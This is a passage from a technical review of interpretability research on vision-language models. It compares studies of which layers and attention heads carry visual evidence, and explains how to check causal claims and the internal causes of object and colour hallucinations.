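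They concluded that the model extracts object information directly in the middle to late layers. But blocking the direct connection in every layer made only 33% of the answers wrong, whereas removing the same group of tokens from the input had made 87% wrong. So for about half the questions, the information could still reach the last token through other tokens, either from the question or from the rest of the picture.

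In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) argue that image information reaches the answer mainly through the question tokens. They studied six kinds of question about attributes, categories, relations and comparisons, mostly in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and blocked attention in windows of nine layers. Blocking attention from the question tokens to the image lowered the correct answer's probability by about 60% in the first few layers, and by about 21% around layer 10 for most kinds of question. The first drop came mainly from patches outside the relevant objects and the second from the objects themselves. In the middle layers, blocking attention from the last token to the question lowered the probability by up to 30% in one task, while blocking its attention to the image had little effect in most tasks.

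Much of the conflict seems to arise because the two groups asked different questions. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, compared object recognition with spatial relations in the same models, mainly Qwen3-VL-4B. They ran the model on a question about one photograph, but replaced the question tokens' hidden states in every layer with those from a run on a different photograph. The answer should match the first photograph if the model takes information directly from the image, and the second if it relies on image information already in the question tokens.

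For recognition in natural photographs, 97% of answers matched the first photograph, whereas for spatial relations, such as whether one object is left of another, 91% matched the second. Only 61 pairs of natural photographs tested recognition, but in a test with 200 pairs of simple coloured shapes, every recognition answer followed the image. Answers about where an object is in the picture depended on the direct route for the shapes and on the question route for natural photographs.

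The prompt's wording also changed the route. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in a recognition prompt, the question tokens began to matter. Zhang and colleagues' dataset includes several question types that offer two options, which would favour the route they found.

Salazar and colleagues also showed that blocking a connection can make the model use the other route. When they blocked the last token's access to the image in every layer, recognition accuracy did not fall, even though the model normally uses that connection. The question tokens still contained enough visual information to answer. Neo and colleagues' blocking results may therefore understate how much LLaVA-1.5 normally depends on direct reading.

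Noise can have a similar effect. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with pure noise and copied in the question's hidden states from the intact run, Qwen3-VL-4B still recognised 82% of the objects in natural photographs. The noisy picture contained no competing object, so the copied states could determine the answer alone. This complicates Li and colleagues' finding that the object's name in the question matters in the middle layers, because they also restored activations against a noisy picture. Salazar and colleagues didn't test yes/no questions. These might resemble their multiple-choice prompts, since they name the object and, in Li and colleagues' wording, list both possible answers, but this is a guess.

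In the experiments with oddly coloured objects in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, patching only the last token left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged. Patching only the text tokens changed no more than 2% of answers, while patching the image tokens had most of the effect of patching everything. This fits a direct route from the image. It seems to contradict the emphasis on the last token, but it needn't conflict with Li and colleagues, because restoring an activation can recover part of a lost probability without changing which answer comes first. The result at the last token must also depend on which layer is patched.

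### Naming an object and locating it

Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same attention heads to recognise an object and to give the coordinates of a box around it. They made a second version of each of 50 photographs, with the object removed and the background filled in. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the run on the original photograph into the run on the edited one, at all the prompt tokens.

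Their score is a recovery rate calculated from perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. A negative score means that copying the head made the correct answer less likely.

Most heads scored near zero. In LLaVA-1.5, the heads with clear effects were mostly in layers 11 to 16 for both tasks. In InternVL3.5 they were in layers 16 to 22, and many heads there had negative scores.

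Of the ten highest-scoring heads for naming and the ten for locating, only two in LLaVA and one in InternVL appeared on both lists. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the two tasks use largely distinct heads. The overlap is proportionally larger in the top 50, where the tasks shared 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two random lists of 50 from that model's 1,024 heads would share only two or three.

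Locating an object also seems to depend on recognising it. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues switched off the heads most important for naming, the model became much worse at drawing boxes around objects, while switching off low-scoring heads had little effect. They infer that the model first identifies the object and then finds its extent. However, some of the damage could come from losing heads that both tasks share, and the experiment measured only locating. Switching off the locating heads and testing whether the model can still name objects would give better evidence of the order.

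The two tasks also depend on different properties of the image tokens. Shuffling all of them barely affected naming but reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's score for locating from 35% to 2%. Shuffling only the tokens inside the object left that score at 35%. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied some of the object's tokens into the patches around it, the predicted box grew to match. LLaVA apparently draws its box around the object's tokens, however they are arranged within the object. InternVL3.5 was more sensitive to that arrangement, and shuffling the object's tokens reduced its score from 73% to 38%.

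For editing, this means a head that helps the model draw a box around a laptop does not necessarily make it say "Yes, there is a laptop".

### Why the studies point to different layers

An earlier trace pointed to the first few layers. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) studied questions that require both a picture and outside knowledge. For example, they showed LLaVA a photograph of the Space Needle and asked "Which city is this building located in?" For the corrupted run, they kept the photograph but replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the answer no longer depended on the picture. They then restored attention and MLP outputs to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle".

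MLP outputs had the strongest effects in layers 1 to 4, compared with layers 4 to 7 in a text-only model with the same language backbone. Basu and colleagues concluded that LLaVA retrieves the information for a visual question earlier than a text-only model retrieves facts, and used this result to choose which weights to edit.

Their trace measures the effect of changing the question's wording, not the object's visual representation. Changing the question leaves the hidden states of LLaVA's image tokens as they were, so restoring them could not have had any effect. The change was at the words "this building", and the early layers are the first to process them, so a strong early effect at those words is not surprising.

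Basu and colleagues changed the words because adding noise had failed. They had added noise to all the image tokens and to the words that refer to the picture, but restoring activations never recovered the answer, even in windows of ten layers. Li and colleagues had more success with noise on the pixels and a simpler question, so noise may still work for some VLM traces.

Basu and colleagues also measured how much each image token contributed to the question through attention. The largest contributions came from roughly the last 36 of the 576 image tokens, in the first layer, and Basu and colleagues suggested that these tokens might summarise the picture. Neo and colleagues tested this idea by preventing the last row of 24 image tokens from reading the others, which made no difference to their object questions. That row covers only part of the 36 tokens, and a factual question might work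 differently, but nobody has shown by intervention that such a summary exists.

Basu and colleagues' results for the later layers are closer to those of the other studies. The words "this building" contributed most to the last token in layers 16 and 17. That contribution was larger when LLaVA answered correctly, but it predicted correctness less well than the model's confidence did (AUROC 0.63 against 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

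*VisiPruner* (2025) blocked attention between image and text in three ranges of layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy on GQA, a large set of questions about photographs, was 62.0% without blocking. It fell to 61.5% with layers 1 to 7 blocked, 51.7% with layers 9 to 15 blocked, and 61.8% with layers 27 to 32 blocked. *What's in the Image?* (2024) also reports that LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 localise objects only in several middle layers.

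These are the main results for LLaVA side by side:

| Study | Question | Intervention | Layers with the strongest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Is the object there? | Restored hidden states after pixel noise | 0–10 at image tokens, 18–31 at the last token |
| Neo and colleagues | What is on the bed? | Blocked the last token from reading the object | 15–24 |
| Basu and colleagues | Which city is this building in? | Restored MLP outputs after changing the question | 1–4 |
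| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | Is the object there, and where? | Restored single heads after removing the object | 11–16 |
| Zhang and colleagues (13B model) | Attributes, relations and comparisons | Blocked the question from reading the image | 0–4, then around 10 |
| *VisiPruner* | Varied questions about photographs | Blocked attention between image and text | 9–15 |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different events in the same computation. Restoring a hidden state shows where information has accumulated, whereas restoring one attention head shows where the model moves it. A state can keep its information for many layers after the move, so the last token's hidden states score highly up to the final layers, while the important heads occupy a short range of middle layers.

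The results for the early layers still conflict. Zhang and colleagues found their largest drop in the correct answer's probability there, but in *VisiPruner*, blocking layers 1 to 7 hardly affected accuracy. These measures can give different results, because an answer whose probability falls by 60%, from 0.90 to 0.36, can still be the most likely one and so count as correct. The models differ too, and Zhang and colleagues note that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA passes less information from the background patches to the question at this stage than the 13-billion version.

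### One laptop through the layers

Together, these results suggest roughly how LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "Is there a laptop in the image?" At the input to the language model, the evidence is mainly in the image tokens on and just around the laptop. The answer still depends on the information in those tokens through about layer 10. During these layers, the question tokens may already be receiving general information about the scene.

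Between about layers 9 and 16, the model transfers the evidence. Blocking attention between image and text does the most damage in these layers, and the most important heads for recognising and locating objects are in layers 11 to 16. The word "laptop" becomes important in the MLPs, and the last token begins to attend strongly to both the word and the patches. From about layer 18, restoring the last token alone recovers much of the answer. The word "laptop" may become readable at the patches around layer 26, probably too late to matter much.

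It is uncertain whether the evidence passes through the word "laptop" or goes directly to the last token. Li and colleagues' results suggest that both happen, but their use of noise may exaggerate the word's role.

The other is when the last token stops taking in information from the image. Neo and colleagues found that blocking layers 21 to 31 still reduced performance by 11%, although the last token should already have the evidence by then. Schaumlöffel and colleagues saw almost no effect from blocking LLaVA's later layers. The type of question might explain this. To answer "What is on the bed?", the model has to find the bed, then identify and name what is on it, which could take longer than confirming that a laptop is there. The sample is also small, at 100 questions, so the difference between Neo and colleagues' worst window and the late one is only about seven answers.

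### What the selection of pictures leaves out

All of these maps are based on successful answers or, for Li and colleagues, on questions about objects that were present. Most of the researchers removed cases in which the model might have guessed. Neo and colleagues discarded pictures if LLaVA still reported an object hidden by noise, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues discarded pictures if a model still reported an object they had erased.

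This was sensible for studying recognition, but it excluded many hallucinations. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked "Is there a … in the image?" about the erased objects, their three models answered "Yes" 56% to 70% of the time. Asking for a list of objects instead reduced the rate to between 27% and 45%. In LLaVA, the heads in layers 11 to 16 carry the evidence for an object the model recognises, but these experiments did not test whether the same heads produce the false "Yes" after the object is erased.

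## How to check that a located site is responsible

A trace of successful answers produces a list of high-scoring sites, such as the attention heads in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5. A high score shows that an activation can change the answer in one experimental setting, but the model may not rely on that activation in normal use, and editing it may do nothing. Researchers need to test a located site further, whether it is a component, a group of tokens or a direction within an activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, treats the evidence as strong when restoring a site brings the behaviour back, damaging it destroys the behaviour, and the effect carries over to new examples.

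### Restoring the site and damaging it

A site is sufficient for an answer if restoring it in the corrupted run brings the answer back, and necessary if damaging it in the clean run makes the answer fail. A site can meet either condition without meeting the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that a researcher who only restores components will miss those that work only in combination, and one who only damages them will miss those that can substitute for each other.

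Salazar and colleagues found that in Qwen3-VL-4B, the question tokens' hidden states were sufficient for recognising most objects when the picture was pure noise, but hardly necessary when the picture was intact.

Whether a site is necessary or sufficient affects which edit is likely to work. Removing a site that is necessary but not sufficient should work, while strengthening it may not. If the site is sufficient but not necessary, strengthening it may help, but removing it alone will probably change little.

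Damaging a site can also make the model fail the laptop question for reasons unrelated to the laptop. If the model can no longer write "Yes" or "No" at all, it will fail every question. The experimenter should therefore also ask about something else in the same picture, such as the cup, and check that the model still answers correctly.

### Ruling out accidents of the experiment

Suppressing any part of a model usually does some harm, so the next step is to compare the effect of suppressing the located sites with that of suppressing an equal number of random ones. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in six VLMs in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, on every attention head to find the heads most closely associated with each of eight skills, including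 recognising objects and scenes. They then scaled the outputs of the top 10% of heads for a skill to almost zero, and did the same to an equal number of random heads.

Suppressing the recognition heads in Gemma-3n-E4B left 21% of answers unaffected, and suppressing random heads left 39% unaffected, so the choice of heads accounts for about 17 points of the 79-point drop. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the figures were 17% for the recognition heads and 86% for random heads, which is much better evidence that the chosen heads matter.

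The random sites should match the located ones in number, type and depth. Ideally they should also have activations of similar size, since removing a large vector tends to do more damage. A single random set is a weak comparison, but if the located set has a larger effect than each of 19 random sets, the probability that it ranked first by chance is 1 in 20.

The researcher should then repeat the experiment with a second method of corruption. A restoring trace could use an edited picture instead of noise, while a damaging experiment needs a different replacement for the activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes three replacements: zeros, the average over a dataset, and the value from another input. It cites an argument for using another input, because zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could actually produce.

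Jiang, Ma and colleagues tried three similar replacements on the same heads of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The percentages are the share of answers after each replacement that another language model judged correct.

| Skill associated with the heads | Output from a different kind of question | Average output for a different kind of question | Output scaled to almost zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects and scenes | 20% | 17% | 17% |
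| Recalling knowledge from language | 13% | 10% | 57% |
| Mathematics | 17% | 37% | 2% |

The three methods agree about the recognition heads. For language knowledge, scaling the outputs has a much weaker effect than the other two methods. The methods rank differently for mathematics, so none is consistently more disruptive than the others.

The choice of cut-off can also create a finding. A trace gives every component a score, and the researcher decides how high a score must be to count. Repeating the selection with slightly different cut-offs shows how much depends on this decision. A common measure of the overlap between two selections $S_1$ and $S_2$ is

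$$J = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share nothing. In InternVL3-14B, for example, Liu and colleagues found 16 components that favour the false answer at their chosen cut-off and 9 at a slightly stricter one, an overlap of 0.56. A claim that depends on the seven borderline components would fail this check.

After fixing the method and cut-off, researchers should test the site on new questions about new pictures. POPE has six questions about each picture, so splitting it by question could put questions about the same picture in both halves.

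Testing on a different dataset is a harder check, and the recognition heads mostly didn't pass it. Jiang, Ma and colleagues suppressed them in the same six models on 200 questions from OK-VQA, which combines pictures with outside knowledge. The score fell from 54% to 7% in one model, but in the other five it fell by at most three points or rose slightly. These figures don't support the paper's claim of a significant drop in all six models. The heads may still matter for the kind of question used to find them, but they don't seem generally necessary for questions about pictures.

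### When two sites carry the same information

Scores for single sites don't show how much each one contributes when several work together. Suppose two attention heads each have a recovery rate of 0.6, and restoring both gives 0.7:

| Invented example | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Restore head A | 0.6 |
| Restore head B | 0.6 |
| Restore both | 0.7 |
| Sum of the separate rates | 1.2 |

The separate rates add up to more than the whole loss, although the two heads together recover only 70% of it. If A is already restored, adding B gains only 0.1. One fair way to divide the credit is to average what each head adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

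$$\frac{0.6 + 0.1}{2} = 0.35$$

Each head then gets 0.35, and the two shares add up to 0.7. The single-site score of 0.6 is more than two thirds higher than each head's share. Real sets of components can overlap even more. In Liu and colleagues' traces, the joint effect was on average about a third of the sum of the separate effects.

These numbers could arise because the heads hold separate copies of the evidence, or because A passes the evidence to B. If A passes it to B, restoring A also repairs B, so restoring both adds little. Damaging A in the clean run helps to distinguish the two cases. If the heads hold separate copies, the model should still give the same answer, because B still has the evidence. If B gets the evidence from A, B loses it too and the answer should fail. An editor who wants to remove the evidence would need to change both heads if they hold separate copies, but only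 one if A passes it to B.

### When later layers compensate

Damaging a component can make it seem less important than it is, even if no other component already held a copy of its information, because later layers may compensate for the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues showed this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a text-only model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ran the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP block at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how the outputs of later blocks changed.

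*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* reports two ways that later layers compensate when an attention block's output is replaced. First, a later attention block can contribute more to the answer, as the one in layer 20 did when the attention output in layer 18 was replaced. Second, the late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's most likely word, lower it less when an attention block that supported the word is missing. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the drop in the word's logit.

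Earlier researchers had suggested that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain them here.

To detect compensation, an experimenter can measure a component's effect in two ways. The total effect is the change in the answer's score when later layers are free to respond. The direct effect is the change when the experimenter holds all the later outputs at their original values. Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Yes". If later layers restore 70% after its removal, they add back 1.4:

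$$\text{total loss} = 2.0 - 1.4 = 0.6$$

The total effect alone would make the head seem less than a third as important as it is in the intact model.

The direct effect leaves out everything a component does through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early attention layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. An object image token in LLaVA can't have a direct effect on the answer, because its information has to reach the last token through attention. A large gap between the total and direct effects is therefore a reason to check which later components changed.

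If VLMs compensate in the same way, switching off a head that promotes "mouse" could reduce the false answer much less than the head's normal contribution suggests. Similarly, when Salazar and colleagues blocked the last token's direct access to the image, recognition continued through the question tokens. But that second route may have existed already rather than being a response to the block, so the result doesn't establish the Hydra effect in VLMs.

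### Directions that open an unused path

Replacing a whole activation is coarse, because one vector can carry information about many things. Researchers sometimes replace only the part along one direction, hoping that it represents a single property such as "a laptop is present". For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^{\top}h' - v^{\top}h)\,v$$

where $h$ is the activation in the run being changed and $h'$ comes from the other run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer in the expected way without using the path that the model normally uses.

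They built a tiny network with three hidden units to show how. For an input $x$, the hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is strongly connected to the output but dormant, because it is always zero.

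If the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 3, the hidden values in the two runs are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(3, 0, 3)$. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units gives $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3$. This matches the output for input 3, even though the patch didn't change the third unit. It happens because the patch uses the difference in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

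Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a text-only model, on sentences about two people such as John and Mary. They trained a search method to look in an MLP block that earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and to find a direction there that would make the model choose the wrong name. They scored each patch by the share of the right name's lead over the wrong name that it removed.

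| Part replaced in the MLP block | Share of the lead removed |
|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% |
| Chosen direction | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the block's output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that cannot | 0% |

Replacing one direction had a far larger effect than replacing the whole activation, which is a warning sign. The whole activation comes from a real run, so its dormant part keeps roughly its usual value. The table also includes a practical test, in which the experimenter removes the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output and patches again. If most of the effect disappears, as it does here, the patch was probably using a path that is normally dormant. A direction in the hidden state at the same layer passed the equivalent test. Patching it eliminated 140.7% of the lead before the corresponding part was removed and 127.5% afterward.

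In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition can count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, so the test may reject good explanations. They also attribute the cases that Makelov and colleagues found to the way that team trained and evaluated its directions.

Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the distinction artificial in their tiny network, because rotating the axes used to describe its hidden units makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They argued that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. They also thought it unlikely that the MLP block really represents the property in two directions whose effects normally cancel, because their results suggest that similar directions exist in every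 MLP block between two components that communicate.

The dispute matters more for explaining a hallucination than for changing the output, since a dormant path may be enough to change it. A successful patch along a trained direction doesn't show that the model used that direction when it hallucinated the mouse. Similarly, an edit to a model's weights can succeed at a place that did not store the fact.

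### Attention maps and probes

Attention maps and probes are cheaper than these interventions, and researchers often use them to support a causal trace. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, tested how well they predict correct answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Many people expect a model to be more trustworthy when its attention is concentrated on one part of the picture. To measure this, they averaged the attention to each patch over all heads in a layer and calculated its entropy:

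$$H = -\sum_{s} m_s \log m_s$$

Here $m_s$ is the share of attention that patch $s$ receives, and a lower $H$ means sharper attention. They also counted how many separate clusters the most attended patches formed.

Neither measure predicted whether an answer was correct. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of clusters, and the confidence intervals ruled out any correlation stronger than about 0.05. For example, when PaliGemma was asked "Is the dog wearing a collar?", its attention formed one tight cluster, but it wrongly answered "No."

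On adversarial POPE questions, other signals did better. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the best layer's hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

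These results describe the shape of the attention but don't show whether it falls on the right object. Attention does contain some information about correctness, since a classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached 0.725. The attended patches also matter causally, since masking the 30% with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Masking the same number of random patches would show how much of this loss depends on which patches are masked.

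The probes predict well, but they don't show what the model uses. For example, a probe could learn that LLaVA often makes mistakes about dining tables and predict errors from the object's name. The probes' advantage over the model's confidence was also less general than the POPE results suggest. Across four benchmarks and three models, they predicted correctness better in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

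Mann and colleagues then zeroed the five entries of LLaVA's last-layer hidden state that mattered most to a probe. Accuracy on 200 questions fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, a net loss of four correct answers, while zeroing five random entries changed nothing. On questions about identifying objects, accuracy fell from 100% to 91.7%, which would fit one error in 12 questions. A figure caption gives a far larger effect for single entries, but the paper's text and results table contradict it.

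In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, randomly removing about half the entries in one late layer lowered accuracy by at most one point. Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA depends on a fragile late bottleneck while the other two models spread the information widely. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because it rests on four answers in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL started at only 55% on the test questions. If those were yes/no questions, Qwen2-VL was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The experiments also only damaged activations, so they tested whether those activations were necessary, not whether they were sufficient.

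An attention map or a probe can suggest where to intervene, but a claim that a site is responsible needs the checks below.

| Check | What failure looks like | What passing helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the site in the corrupted run | The answer stays lost | The site lacks enough information to bring the answer back |
| Damage the site in the clean run | The answer survives | The model can answer without the site |
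| Use equal numbers of random sites | They have a similar effect | Any intervention of that size would do the same |
| Use a second corruption or replacement | The effect disappears or moves | The effect comes from one method |
| Change the cut-off slightly | The conclusion depends on borderline components | The cut-off created the finding |
| Use new pictures, then another dataset | The effect disappears | The site matters only for the original questions |
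| Restore several sites together | The joint recovery is far below the sum | The sites' separate scores count the same contribution twice |
| Hold later outputs fixed after damage | The direct loss is much larger than the total loss | Compensation hides the site's contribution |
| Remove the disconnected part of a direction | Most of the effect disappears | The patch works only by opening an unused path |

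## What happens inside the model when it names an absent object

Each of the three possible causes of a false "Yes" about the mouse should leave different evidence inside the model, and each calls for a different edit.

| Possible cause | What researchers should find inside the model | Edit that might help |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder can't tell a mouse from a shadow | The image tokens are ambiguous or resemble those of a real mouse | Removing the misleading image tokens, or using a better encoder |
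| The language model fails to use good visual evidence | The image tokens distinguish the two, but the evidence has little effect on the answer | Strengthening the route from the image tokens to the last token |
| A learned association outweighs the evidence | The evidence reaches the last token, but some components push harder towards the false answer | Weakening those components |

The internal evidence suggests that different errors have different causes. When a model gives the wrong colour for an object, the visual evidence has usually reached the language model. Many false objects in captions seem to depend on an ambiguous part of the picture. In yes/no questions, a general tendency to answer "Yes" may also be important.

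### A blue banana that the model calls yellow

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue banana. The final layer favoured the visible colour over the object's usual one in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

Probes trained to read the visible colour from the models' hidden states already had an AUROC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the language model. Their confidence was about the same whether the model later gave the right or wrong colour. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it averaged 0.653 for right answers and 0.650 for wrong ones, although there were only 33 wrong answers. The colour information was therefore available even when the model answered wrongly.

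To test whether the models use it, the researchers showed nine of them the picture of the blue banana and replaced every token's hidden state in one layer with its value from a run on a picture of a yellow banana. In 60% to 84% of cases, the answer changed from the visible colour to the usual one.

We can learn little about the chosen layer from this result, because replacing every hidden state makes the rest of the run identical to the yellow-banana run. Replacing only the image tokens is more informative. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing them at around layer 12 of 32 produced 77 of the 78 changes, so the evidence that determined the colour was still in the image tokens at that point. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing them produced 57 of 82 changes, which suggests some of the evidence had already moved to the text tokens.

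None of these patches could have corrected a wrong answer, because the replacement states came from ordinary pictures, where the visible colour is also the usual one. The experiment shows that the image tokens matter when the model answers "blue", but not why it sometimes answers "yellow".

In a second experiment, the researchers did try to correct wrong answers. They took the average difference between hidden states for recoloured and ordinary pictures and added it to every token in one layer. At layer 3, this raised InternVL2's accuracy on 293 questions from 83.6% to 87.0%. Edits at layers 19 and 26 gained at most 0.3 points, even though the logit lens shows the visible colour overtaking the usual one at around layer 21 in that model.

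### Heads that supply the remembered colour

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed a picture of a blue strawberry to five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour a strawberry usually is. The models did well on the first question, but only 18% to 56% of their answers to the second were correct, because they often gave the colour in the picture. Here the picture overrides general knowledge, which is the opposite of what the usual account of hallucination would predict.

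For their causal experiments, Lietzow and colleagues kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. Working on one attention head at a time, they copied its output at the last token from the "usually" run into the "this strawberry" run, and then in the other direction. They scored each patch by the share of the logit difference it transferred.

Only 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads had a marked effect on the answer. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 24 heads moved the answer towards that of the run their outputs came from, and 14 moved it away. Lietzow and colleagues call the first group promoting heads. They then set the outputs of all the promoting heads to zero at the last token and counted how many answers switched to the competing colour.

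| Model | "Usually" answers that switched | "This strawberry" answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models output what is visible by default, and that a few heads have to add stored knowledge to override this default. Most of these heads are in the second half of the network. Some of the later ones write the colour word directly into the hidden state, while earlier ones control which information reaches the last token. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads do this partly by moving attention between the image and the text. In PaliGemma, the heads change the content they pass on while their attention stays nearly the same.

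The contrast between the two columns partly reflects how the researchers chose the heads. They compared two questions about the same picture, which favours heads that respond to the word "usually". When they kept the question the same and changed the picture, removing the heads this selected switched 1.8% to 40.6% of the visual answers, depending on the model. So in some models, visual answers also depend on particular heads, though less than the remembered answers do.

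The effect extends beyond colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the test on unusual scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, where the competing answers are "sand" and "snow". They found mostly the same promoting heads, and removing them changed between 38% and 59% of the knowledge answers and between 4% and 14% of the visual ones. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures, and the difference was not statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT.

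Patching the last token worked here but changed almost nothing in the banana experiments, probably partly because of the layer patched. In LLaVA-1.5, the banana patch was at around layer 12 of 32, before most of the evidence had reached the last token. In Lietzow and colleagues' experiments, the layers that mattered began between 52% and 76% of the way through each model.

Lietzow and colleagues removed the promoting heads on questions about the picture, such as "Is there a mouse in the image?", only when the model already answered correctly. Their results therefore don't show whether removing the heads would correct a wrong answer, such as saying there is a mouse when there isn't.

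### Attention to an object that isn't there

When LLaVA-1.5-7B names an object in a caption, its attention to the image is highest in layers 20 to 27, and in those layers it is about the same for real and hallucinated objects. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report this in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, which tests a common explanation for hallucinated objects, that the model pays too little attention to the image. They measured how much attention the model gave to the image tokens as it produced each word of its captions for 500 COCO photographs. The supplement reports the same result for LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

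This makes a simple lack of attention an unlikely explanation, but earlier layers may still differ. In question-answering traces of LLaVA-1.5, the most important heads were in layers 11 to 16, before the range that Wang and colleagues compared. They also tested a detector from *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), which uses the total attention to the image in layers 5 to 18. It found 72% of the hallucinated objects, and 65% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of all objects in LLaVA's captions. The attention in these layers therefore seems to carry some information about hallucination.

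Wang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the three image tokens that received the most attention. The lens usually gave the object's name or a related word for real objects, but usually not for hallucinated ones. This fits the low logit-lens confidence that Jiang and colleagues found for hallucinated objects. A detector based on this difference found 80% of the hallucinated objects, and 79% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated.

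To find out whether the attended regions caused the error, researchers covered those regions in the photograph and had the model write a new caption. They attributed the error to visual uncertainty if the false object disappeared from the caption, and to a prior expectation from the context if it remained. Errors attributed to visual uncertainty were about twice as common.

In one photograph, LLaVA-1.5 attended to folds of clothing and shadows while naming a handbag that wasn't there. When Wang and colleagues covered the folds and shadows, the handbag disappeared from the caption. In another photograph, a model described a microwave in a kitchen that had none. Covering the region it had attended to did not remove the microwave from the description, and the model attended to a different region instead.

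The two-to-one ratio may overstate the role of vision. Any change to a photograph can alter the whole caption, so a false object can disappear even if the covered region was unrelated to it. For example, when Wang and colleagues covered the region linked to a false bicycle, the new caption was shorter and left out a car as well as the bicycle. Covering random regions of the same size would show how often false objects disappear by chance.

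Even when the region matters, the encoder may not be the only cause. If the encoder had mistaken the shadows for a handbag, the logit lens would probably have given "handbag" there, but it gave "bottle". For the false bicycle, it gave "truck" or "motor". These regions seem to lack a clear identity, and the language model may supply the object that fits the scene. The CLIP test in *NoLan* also suggested that the encoder may contribute to some false objects.

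Wang and colleagues used a different remedy for each type. They covered the region when they suspected visual uncertainty, and otherwise mixed the logit-lens scores from the attended region into the model's output. Together, the remedies reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions containing a false object from 49.8% to 26.8%. On AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 annotated images, the share of real objects that the model mentioned stayed at about 51%. The remedies work well together on these measures, but these results don't show how much each one contributed or whether the division into two types is correct.

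### Answering "Yes" regardless of the picture

A model may falsely answer "Yes" simply because it tends to agree, without any belief-like representation of a mouse. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, gave models statements that clearly contradicted the picture, such as "The couch is above the teddy bear" when it wasn't. LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted 78% of them and Qwen-VL-Chat 75%. LLaVA also almost never changed its answer when Thube reversed a statement, for example by replacing "left" with "right".

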